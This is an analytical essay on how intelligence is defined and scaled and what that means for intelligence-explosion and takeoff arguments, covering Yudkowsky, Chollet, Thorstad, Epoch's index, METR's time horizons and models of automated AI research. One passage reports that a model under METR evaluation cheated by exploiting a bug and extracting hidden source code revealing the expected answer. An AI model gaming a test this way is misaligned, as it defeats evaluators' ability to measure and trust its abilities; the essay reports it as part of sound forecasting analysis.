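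In a takeoff, the environment that matters is the one we live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you wouldn't want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving software would be much better at driving and worse at nearly everything else. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Simplicity may be a sensible guide for an agent that knows nothing about its environment, but designers of real machines know a great deal about where those machines will operate.

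### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's measure starts from a result the system actually achieves. In his 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power*, he proposes listing the possible outcomes, ranking them by the system's own preferences, and counting how many are at least as good as the one it got. The smaller that share of the total, the greater the optimization power:

bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

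Suppose a program is looking for the fastest way to wire a small circuit. There are 1,048,576 (2^20) ways to wire it, so a program that finds the fastest has exerted 20 bits of optimization power. If it finds only the 1,024th fastest, it has exerted 10 bits, and if it finds one in the middle of the ranking, it has exerted 1 bit.

A score in bits for how well a system achieves the outcomes it prefers is easy to calculate for circuits but much harder for something like persuading a parliament, because somebody has to decide what counts as a separate outcome. A burglar who opens a safe with 1,048,576 possible combinations gets 20 bits if we count combinations, but 1 bit if we count only open and shut. We also need to know the system's preferences in advance. If we infer them from the result, a stone that rolls down a hill can have as many bits as we like, because we can define its preferred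 outcome as the exact spot where it landed.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later comparison of several such measures, includes a default distribution, which describes what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. This is an improvement, because a doctor shouldn't get much credit for a patient's recovery if nearly everyone recovers without treatment. But the number of bits then depends on the default, just as Υ depends on the reference machine.

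Optimization power has more room to grow than Υ. The limit is 20 bits in the circuit example, but it is higher for a harder problem with more possible outcomes. Going from 10 bits to 20 is a doubling if one counts bits, but a 1,024-fold improvement if one goes by the size of the target.

### Dividing by resources

A program that found the best circuit by trying all 1,048,576 would get the full 20 bits, which seems too generous. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised a related problem. Programs can now play provably correct checkers, and the commenter thought part of the argument there implied that checkers requires no optimization power, since a program solves it "as deterministically as water running downhill". If we count only outcomes, the program still hits a small target, but doing so no longer seems impressive once we have a mechanical way to do it.

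Yudkowsky answered in his next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, on 28 October 2008. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, we get from optimization power to intelligence by dividing by the resources used, or by the amount of optimization that went into making the system. Suppose two programs have to find a secret number between 1 and 1,048,576 by asking yes-or-no questions. One asks about each number in turn and may need about a million questions. The other halves the remaining range with each question and needs 20. Both exert 20 bits of optimization, but the second gets one bit per question, while the first may get as little as about 0.00002.

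Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted this definition in their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They defined intelligence as an agent's capacity to optimize the world efficiently, across many domains, according to its own preferences. They hoped to avoid the objections to human-centred notions of intelligence, and the definition does not mention humans. But anyone applying it must still decide how much each domain counts and how to value the resources an agent uses. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* argued that this value depends on the agent's goals, because something is only a resource to you if you could have used it for something else you want. Two agents with very different goals may therefore have no common unit for measuring the resources they use.

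Legg and Hutter keep resources out of their definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They think efficiency is an important goal for AI research but separate from intelligence.

For a takeoff argument, both sides have a point. If a machine exerts 20 bits with one data centre and its successor exerts 30 bits with three, the successor can hit a target about a thousand times smaller, but the bits per data centre have fallen by half. Judged only by efficiency, the machines are getting stupider, but the total alone leaves out the two extra data centres, an omission that Hanson's phrase "given fixed resources" prevents. A takeoff that came mostly from buying hardware might not count as an intelligence explosion on Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition, but I don't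 see why that would make it less worrying.

### Learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The calculation must account for the system's *priors* (what it knew or had built in at the start), its *experience* (how much it practised) and the *generalization difficulty* (how far the tasks differ from what it practised). He thinks measuring performance is the wrong approach, and calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence".

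If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new board game equally well, one that needed a hundred practice games is more intelligent than one that needed ten million. The starting knowledge has to be the same because a developer could otherwise achieve any score by adding data or writing the answers into the program.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses learning efficiency as a candidate for a universal definition and quotes an older phrase for the same idea, "the capacity to acquire capacity". This definition doesn't establish that intelligence feeds back on itself, though the phrase suggests it. A program that learns board games quickly can't necessarily design one that learns them even faster.

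Chollet's formal version uses the same branch of mathematics as Υ, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. In practice, it is also very hard to tell what a model already knew if its developers trained it on much of the internet. The ranking depends on the range of tasks, which Chollet acknowledges more openly than Legg and Hutter do. He says intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that we should compare general AI with people on tasks that assume similar basic knowledge.

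For some tasks, learning efficiency clearly can't explode. If people can work out the rule of a puzzle from three examples, a better learner might need only two or one, which is at most a threefold improvement. There is far more room for improvement in skills that take people ten years to learn.

A machine may also matter a great deal to a takeoff after it has stopped learning, for example if it already knows how to design excellent chips. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which proposes a similar measure, notes that a deployed system that no longer learns has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but that this doesn't mean it has no intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) seems right to treat efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence and to doubt that it captures the whole intuitive notion.

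### Chollet against the explosion

Two years before he published his definition, Chollet argued in the essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence is always specialised for some way of life and depends on a body, an environment and a culture. In his view, most of what people can do comes from the tools, books and institutions that earlier people left them, so a better brain on its own would soon be limited by its surroundings.

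He also argued that we already know how self-improving systems behave, because science is one. It produces tools and ideas that help scientists do more science, and the number of researchers has doubled every 15 to 20 years. Yet in his judgement, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had in the previous fifty years. He concluded that exponentially growing effort had produced only steady progress, and he saw no reason to expect anything different from AI.

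The argument from science has the strength of not depending on any definition of intelligence. But it needs a scale for scientific progress, and the essay gives broad impressions instead of a measurement. Science has also grown mainly by adding more people of about the same ability, so its growth is evidence about what happens when we add minds, and only indirect evidence about what happens when each generation of minds is better than the last.

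### A 95% score

Chollet designed a test, ARC, to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles manageable, and memorised answers shouldn't help much because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle.

In May 2025 the best AI models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 95%. That same month ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published results for OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, on a newer version of the test, and said it was not claiming the model was artificial general intelligence (AGI).

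This is consistent because the score counts solved puzzles, while the definition concerns how much preparation went into solving them. The models might have become much better at learning new things in general, had a lot of practice on similar puzzles, or used far more computing power on each one, and the percentage alone doesn't show which. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one type of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that type of puzzle.

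If people had really accepted the definition "intelligence is what ARC measures", the 95% score would have settled at least part of the argument about whether the models were generally intelligent. They kept arguing, which suggests they were judging the test by a notion of intelligence they already had.

### Pointing instead of defining

By 2013 Yudkowsky himself thought his definition might be unsuited to this purpose. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares the situation to early scientists asking why fire is hot. If asked what they mean by "fire", they can point to the bright orange stuff coming out of the burning sticks. If they say that fire is the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, they have put a theory into the question, and in this case a false one.

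Yudkowsky uses examples instead of a formal definition. He describes intelligence as the stuff that comes out of brains and can play chess, price bonds, invent guns and work out gravity from lights in the sky. He had already defined it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", but he devised that definition for other purposes, and it is hard to apply to history because we can't learn much from the historical record about how narrow a range of outcomes anyone achieved. He adds that if a machine can build a shell of solar collectors around a star, it hardly matters whether we call it intelligent.

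He also shows how a precise definition can mislead. One writer defined self-improvement as an increase in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated system. Under that definition, self-improvement is provably extremely slow, growing only as the logarithm of time. But a machine doesn't need to improve in that sense to invent powerful technology, so we can't use the proof to predict what machines will do. Similarly, the limit on Υ would be reassuring only if we knew that a machine close to it couldn't do much more than people can.

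Pointing to examples can also mislead, because the examples may not belong together. Lava and red-hot iron are bright, orange and hot, like burning sticks, but they aren't burning. A chemist who grouped them with the sticks would look for a common explanation that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky's list ranges from pricing bonds to discovering gravity, so he is assuming that these abilities have something important in common.

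A formal definition would also leave the measuring still to be done. Yudkowsky wants to know the returns on reinvesting cognitive improvements, and he compares this reinvestment to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction in 1942. On average, each neutron in the reactor led to 1.0006 new ones, enough for the reaction to double every two minutes. If the number had been below 1, the reaction would have died out. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who ran the experiment, could count neutrons, but there is no agreed unit of cognitive improvement.

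Hanson argued in 2008 that new abstractions should be shown to work on familiar cases before anyone uses them to predict unprecedented ones (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). He thought the economics of growth had met this standard but the concept of optimization power had not.

Hanson's own starting point doesn't mention intelligence. One type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other, and sometimes a set of tools aid each other in a circle, so the whole set improves quickly. Hanson thinks these bursts usually end soon, and that at most three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth. He asks us to imagine a company, UberTool, that plans to secretly improve its tools in this way until it can take over the world.

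The closest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people had any of them. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools don't seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

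Yudkowsky replied that the difference was partly due to what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the term.

The complaint was fair, but we could make the term precise without first agreeing on what intelligence is. We could compare how long Engelbart's team took to build a new tool using its old tools and using its improved ones. The loop was weak if the mouse and hypertext saved 5% of the time, and strong if they saved half. This comparison is much closer to what Chalmers' argument needs than Υ, bits of optimization power or a score on ARC, because it measures what one generation contributes to the next.

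## Does the choice of scale decide whether anything explodes?

Comparing what one generation of machines contributes to the next requires a scale, and the conclusion can depend on which scale we choose. Chalmers concedes that an argument that succeeds on one measure will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps its logarithm.

### One line of machines, two scales

If each machine in a line builds a successor with twice its own G, a machine with a G of 4 builds one with 8, and a later machine with a G of 16 builds one with 32. The later builder has four times the G of the earlier one, and its successor has four times the G of the earlier one's successor. G therefore strictly tracks G′, the ability to build machines with G, and Chalmers' premise holds.

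We can instead score each machine by the base-2 logarithm of its G, which is the number of doublings needed to reach that G from 1. The builders then score 2 and 4, and their successors score 3 and 5. The better builder scores twice as high as the other, but its successor scores only 1.67 times as high as the other's successor, so strict tracking fails. If we start from the machine with a G of 4, whose new score is 2, a 100-fold rise takes 7 generations on the old scale and 198 on the new one.

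This doesn't refute the argument, though, because the premise only has to be true on one scale, provided that a large number on that scale means a machine far beyond people. The two 100-fold rises also end at different machines, one with a G of about 400 and the other with a G of 2^200, or about 10^60. Changing the scale doesn't change which generation a particular machine arrives in.

Defenders of the takeoff argument can't prove an explosion by changing the scale either, because labeling successive machines 1, 2, 4, 8 makes their progress look explosive even if they have almost stopped improving.

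### Epoch's index and METR's horizon

Two widely quoted measures of AI progress differ in almost exactly this way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which boils down a model's scores on many benchmarks to one number. It uses item response theory, a method that test designers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

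1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. In Epoch's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by fitting them to the known scores.

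Those scores don't determine where zero is or how large a point is. Epoch AI chooses both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, which puts GPT-4 at 125.8. GPT-5's score is 19% higher than GPT-4's only because of this choice, so the percentage doesn't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, GPT-4 would have 25.8 and GPT-5 nearly twice as much, and the formula would predict the same benchmark scores. Epoch warns readers that absolute values are meaningless, but it treats equal gaps as equal, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. In Stevens' terms, this makes the index an interval scale.

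The other measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its hundred-odd software tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts to get each task's length. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length. The model's horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If a model has a one-hour horizon and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, it should complete 67% of half-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks.

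This is the same S-shaped curve as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. But METR reports the horizon itself, in minutes or hours. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with a larger set of tasks and put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214. That is about six doublings, or roughly four ECI points per doubling. (Epoch's own rule of thumb, from when it launched the index, was five.)

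We can also put each measure on the other's kind of scale:

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 125.8 | 150.0 | 24.2 points |
| ECI, rescaled to double every 4 points | 1 | 66 | 66-fold |
| Time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61-fold |
| Base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes | 1.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 points |

A steady climb in the top row is exponential growth in the second, and both rows fit the benchmark scores equally well. Doubling every four points is also an arbitrary choice. If the rescaled index doubled with every point, GPT-5 would be about 19 million times as capable as GPT-4. Charts can hide the difference between steady and exponential growth. METR's best-known chart, for example, has a logarithmic axis, and Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a straight line on such an axis means exponential growth.

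### Newer models, wider errors

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons, lowering them by up to 20%. The correction reduces GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes by at most 43 minutes, or a third of a doubling, and hardly changes the comparison with the ECI.

The uncertainty about newer models is much larger. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. Those limits are 3.7 doublings apart, more than half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

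METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which it had cheated by exploiting a bug or breaking the rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

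METR's original paper compared different shapes of growth, and an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But the comparison only included models up to March 2025. With errors this wide, it is hard to tell whether growth has since become faster than exponential, even if hours are the right scale.

### Thorstad's case against the growth claims

Thorstad describes the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this claim needs a ratio scale for intelligence. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach human levels of it.

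He distinguishes relative from absolute growth. A rise from 1 to 2 is the same relative growth as a rise from 2 to 4, but the same absolute growth as a rise from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years. He says most defenders therefore have hyperbolic growth in mind, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

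Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- Claims this extraordinary need very strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a computation can be sped up without limit and the rest can't, the whole thing gets only ten times faster.
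- Physical limits get in the way. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding.

The last of these is partly a matter of scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent improve tenfold every decade. In his 2024 article, Thorstad invites anyone who dislikes his metrics to supply others that show exponential increases, and says that nobody has offered a plausible one. A year later, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That meets his challenge as phrased, but the challenge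 is too easy, since the odds of winning at chess would meet it too.

His figures for computer chips have the same weakness. He says the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, but he counts output in doublings of the number of transistors on a chip, each of which took ever more effort. If the number doubled every two years, chips ended up with about 3 million times as many transistors, and each doubling added about 3 million times as many as before for 18 times the effort. Counted in transistors, productivity rose more than 160,000-fold. The drug figures are harder to reverse by changing the unit, because an approved drug is the same unit in both periods (though some drugs do far more good than others). The bottleneck argument doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence, since it is about how long a computation takes.

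Thorstad's strongest argument is about scale. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. Anyone who accepts this, he says, must explain what they mean by intelligence, and why more intelligence in that sense should bring a proportionate gain in design ability or give a machine godlike powers. A defender of the intelligence explosion can always find a scale on which intelligence has exploded, but if it has already risen 33-million-fold on that scale, a further thousandfold rise doesn't sound like the end of human dominance.

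Thorstad adds that Chalmers' example of Turing comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements. He also says that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

### When the scale changes the prediction

So far, rescaling has only changed how we describe a given series of machines. It can do more when a model includes an assumption about proportions. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (the difficulty of improving it further). He supposes that constant effort would double a system's capability every 18 months, which means that each unit of effort adds more as the system becomes more capable. If the system takes over the work and supplies effort in proportion to its own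 capability, the growing effort and the growing return on each unit of it together produce hyperbolic growth.

Thorstad replies that the historical record shows neither constant effort nor doubling intelligence. But if Bostrom is right about both, and we measure capability on a logarithmic scale, constant effort adds a constant number of points. If the system supplies effort in proportion to its score on this scale, the score grows exponentially. The original measure of capability then grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite at a finite date.

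The same assumption, "effort is proportional to capability", leads to these different futures when capability is measured on two scales. At most one version of the assumption can be true of a real system. Which one depends on how much more research a better system actually gets done, and we can't settle that by choosing units.

### What rescaling can't change

Switching to another scale that ranks machines in the same order doesn't change the date when a machine first does some particular thing, such as designing a chip that beats every human design. It therefore doesn't change the calendar time between two such milestones. For example, "AI went from matching one good engineer to outperforming a whole laboratory in eight months" uses no unit of intelligence. A fast takeoff can be described in the same way, provided that somebody specifies which achievements count as human-level and which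 count as far beyond it.

Claims about acceleration depend more on the choice of scale. The simplest hyperbolic curve starts at 1, reaches 2 after nine months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Plotting 1 − 1/G instead of G turns it into a straight line from 0 to 1, so progress looks steady. On both scales, within 18 months the machines pass every milestone they will ever pass. Someone who says that milestones are arriving at shorter and shorter intervals has to defend the choice of milestones, because picking later milestones that are closer together is enough to shorten the intervals.

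A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents the method behind the ECI, partly as a way to detect rapid accelerations. METR has since used an index of this type to look for one, in an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal research published in November 2026. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which it described as "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year".

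Suppose such an index rises from 120 to 130 and then to 140 in two years, and reaches 159 a year later. A smooth rescaling stretches the index by the same factor just below 140 and just above it, so the pace still jumps 1.9-fold at that point. Only a scale with a sharp bend exactly where AI was in October 2025 would remove the jump, and that bend would be hard to justify. The comparison between whole years is less secure, because the 19 points above 140 may be easier to gain than the 20 below it, contrary to the formula's assumption.

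According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. METR estimated the true speed-up on well-defined tasks at 1.3 to 3 times.

### Do hours and money escape the problem?

An obvious defence is to use units that mean something outside the test, such as hours. Four hours is twice two hours, and the scale doesn't have to be anchored to a particular version of Claude.

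It is less clear that a machine with twice the horizon has twice the ability. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises METR's care in collecting tasks but calls the time a human expert needs a flawed measure of a problem's difficulty. METR's data show that tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

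The growth rate may differ too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks AI completes in real research are much shorter, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. His comparison covers different kinds of work measured in the same unit, so agreeing to count in hours doesn't settle how fast AI is improving.

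The horizon may be a good way to track AI's progress towards the human level, but a takeoff argument is mainly about what happens after that. A machine that could complete half of the tasks people can do at every length would have an infinite horizon, even if it were no better than people at any of them. And a task that no person can do has no length in human working time.

Money avoids some of this, because you can spend it on people, computers or both. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% speed-up takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.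 Six AI models then worked on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no speed-up that held up, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

Dollars form a ratio scale, but a rise from $0 to $3,300 has no growth rate, and a fall in the price of computing would raise an AI's horizon even if the AI stayed the same. Even with a dollar scale, the results need a scale of their own. Since May 2024 the contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. A 1% speed-up saved 27 seconds at the start but saves barely one second now. If each 1% speed-up had cost $2,500 throughout, the cost per second saved would still have risen more than twentyfold.

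One reason to prefer percentages here is that they show how much an improvement helps the next round of research. A researcher who trains models all day can run 1% more experiments after a 1% speed-up, whether each run used to take two minutes or 45. This reason would hold even if nobody had ever priced the work in dollars.

For AI that builds AI, this suggests timing each round of development, much as one could have timed Engelbart's team with its old and new tools. If successive rounds take twelve, eight and five months, development seems to be speeding up. But a company could also shorten the rounds by releasing smaller improvements more often, so someone has to decide in advance what each new system must be able to do.

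## Do current takeoff models avoid the word, and what replaces it?

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised a short equation for a takeoff:

dI/dt = O/R

This is the model that Thorstad criticised, in which intelligence (I) grows at a rate equal to optimization power (O) divided by recalcitrance (R).

Benthall (2015) notes in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom gives no unit for any of the three quantities, which makes the equation hard to test. If a company doubles its research budget and its next model improves no more than the last one did, a defender of the equation can always say that recalcitrance has doubled.

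Benthall keeps the equation and works out what follows from different assumptions. He supposes that human researchers supply a fixed amount of optimization power and that the system supplies more as its intelligence rises. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, perhaps because researchers find the easy improvements first, growth levels off at a constant number of points a year, which Benthall says would not be an explosion.

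But that conclusion also depends on the unit of measurement. Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 24 points on Epoch's index and a 61-fold rise on METR's scale, so a constant number of points a year is reassuring only if we know how large an improvement a point represents.

Benthall then replaces intelligence with something more definite, the ability to predict. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Any given hardware limits accuracy and speed. Starting assumptions are, by definition, the ones a system has before it sees any data, so it can't reason its way to better ones. And data has to come from the outside world. He concludes that an AI couldn't explode just by rewriting its own software. He shows that limits exist, but a program running at a millionth of the best possible speed could still double its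 speed about twenty times.

Later modellers also replaced intelligence with something they could measure, though they mostly chose the efficiency of AI software.

### Years of progress in months

In September 2026, a large group including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a warning about automated AI research. Their paper, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, defines an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* defines it similarly, as very fast progress that results from AI systems designing better AI systems.

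Neither definition requires a scale of intelligence, because both compare the pace of progress with an earlier pace. They do require a unit of progress. Forecasters often use effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips do the work of twice as many.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of growth in both parts of effective compute. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year, and a common estimate is that software efficiency grows threefold a year. With the lower hardware figure, effective compute rises 12-fold in a normal year and 1,728-fold, or nearly 11 doublings, in three. To fit three normal years of progress into four months, effective compute would have to double about every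 11 days.

### Doublings of software efficiency

Nobody expects chip factories to grow that fast, so most of the growth would have to come from software. Whether software could provide it depends mainly on what modellers call r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles.

Suppose researchers have spent 100 researcher-years on making AI software more efficient, and r is 1. The total must reach 200 for efficiency to double, 400 for it to double again, and 800 for a third doubling. These doublings take 100, 200 and 400 researcher-years of new work, so a human workforce of constant size would need twice as long for each doubling as for the last.

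Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time their software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many of them can run. If each doubling in efficiency also requires twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

If r is 2, total research effort has to rise by only 41% for each doubling of efficiency. The work needed for each doubling then also grows by 41% while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long as the last. In general, the factor is 2^(1/r − 1). The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

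| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient in every row, so r makes an enormous difference. (The formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work in the same time. If they get in one another's way, r = 1 is still the border between speeding up and slowing down, but everything on either side of it happens more gradually.)

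Current estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. One can estimate r by comparing the growth rate of software efficiency with that of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental computing power tripled each year, though the figures they cite for staff range from a doubling to a tripling. The next table shows the values of r that their assumption implies for the different estimates of software progress they list.

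| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied r | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 3.3 times as long as the last |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 1.15 times |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.00 | the same time |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 0.92 times |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 0.70 times |

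Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which puts r at exactly 1. In a 2025 forecast for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Whether a best guess falls slightly above or below the border of 1 means little, because the errors are much larger than the distance to it.

### Do the chips run out?

AI researchers also need to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into the final training of its products. If a company gets a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them may have to wait to run their experiments.

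Suppose, for example, that research effort is the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of experiments. Doubling the researchers alone then increases research effort by only 41%. At r = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 41% longer than the last, and progress speeds up only if r is above 2. Only the highest of the five estimates in the table would still produce an acceleration, and only barely.

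Forethought replies to this objection in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run a growing number of experiments. If the number of experiments doubles along with the number of researchers, the threshold returns to r = 1.

This works if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they have to test each idea in a model as large as the next product, and every product uses all the chips available, better algorithms won't let them run more tests. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate from AI companies' spending how well researchers can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

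Some software improvements may also be useless without more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising efficiency further has no effect. They also give a good reason not to take this case too literally. Researchers may have discovered algorithms that suit huge models because their companies kept buying more chips, and with a fixed supply of chips they would have looked for different algorithms.

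People can also be the bottleneck. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's AI now produces code faster than the company's staff can review it. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for a similar reason: progress will stall once the steps that AI can't help with account for most of the cost.

### How long does one round take?

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the name "intelligence explosion" doesn't fit this kind of model. In the r = 2 row, the software becomes more efficient and more copies of it run, but no copy is cleverer than the first. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower limit on what could happen, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. He says there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

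His main argument is about how long each doubling would take. In the r = 2 row, all the doublings together take about 41 months, and the thirtieth would have to take about 23 minutes. In that time, the AI researchers would need to think of an improvement, test it and build it into the next system.

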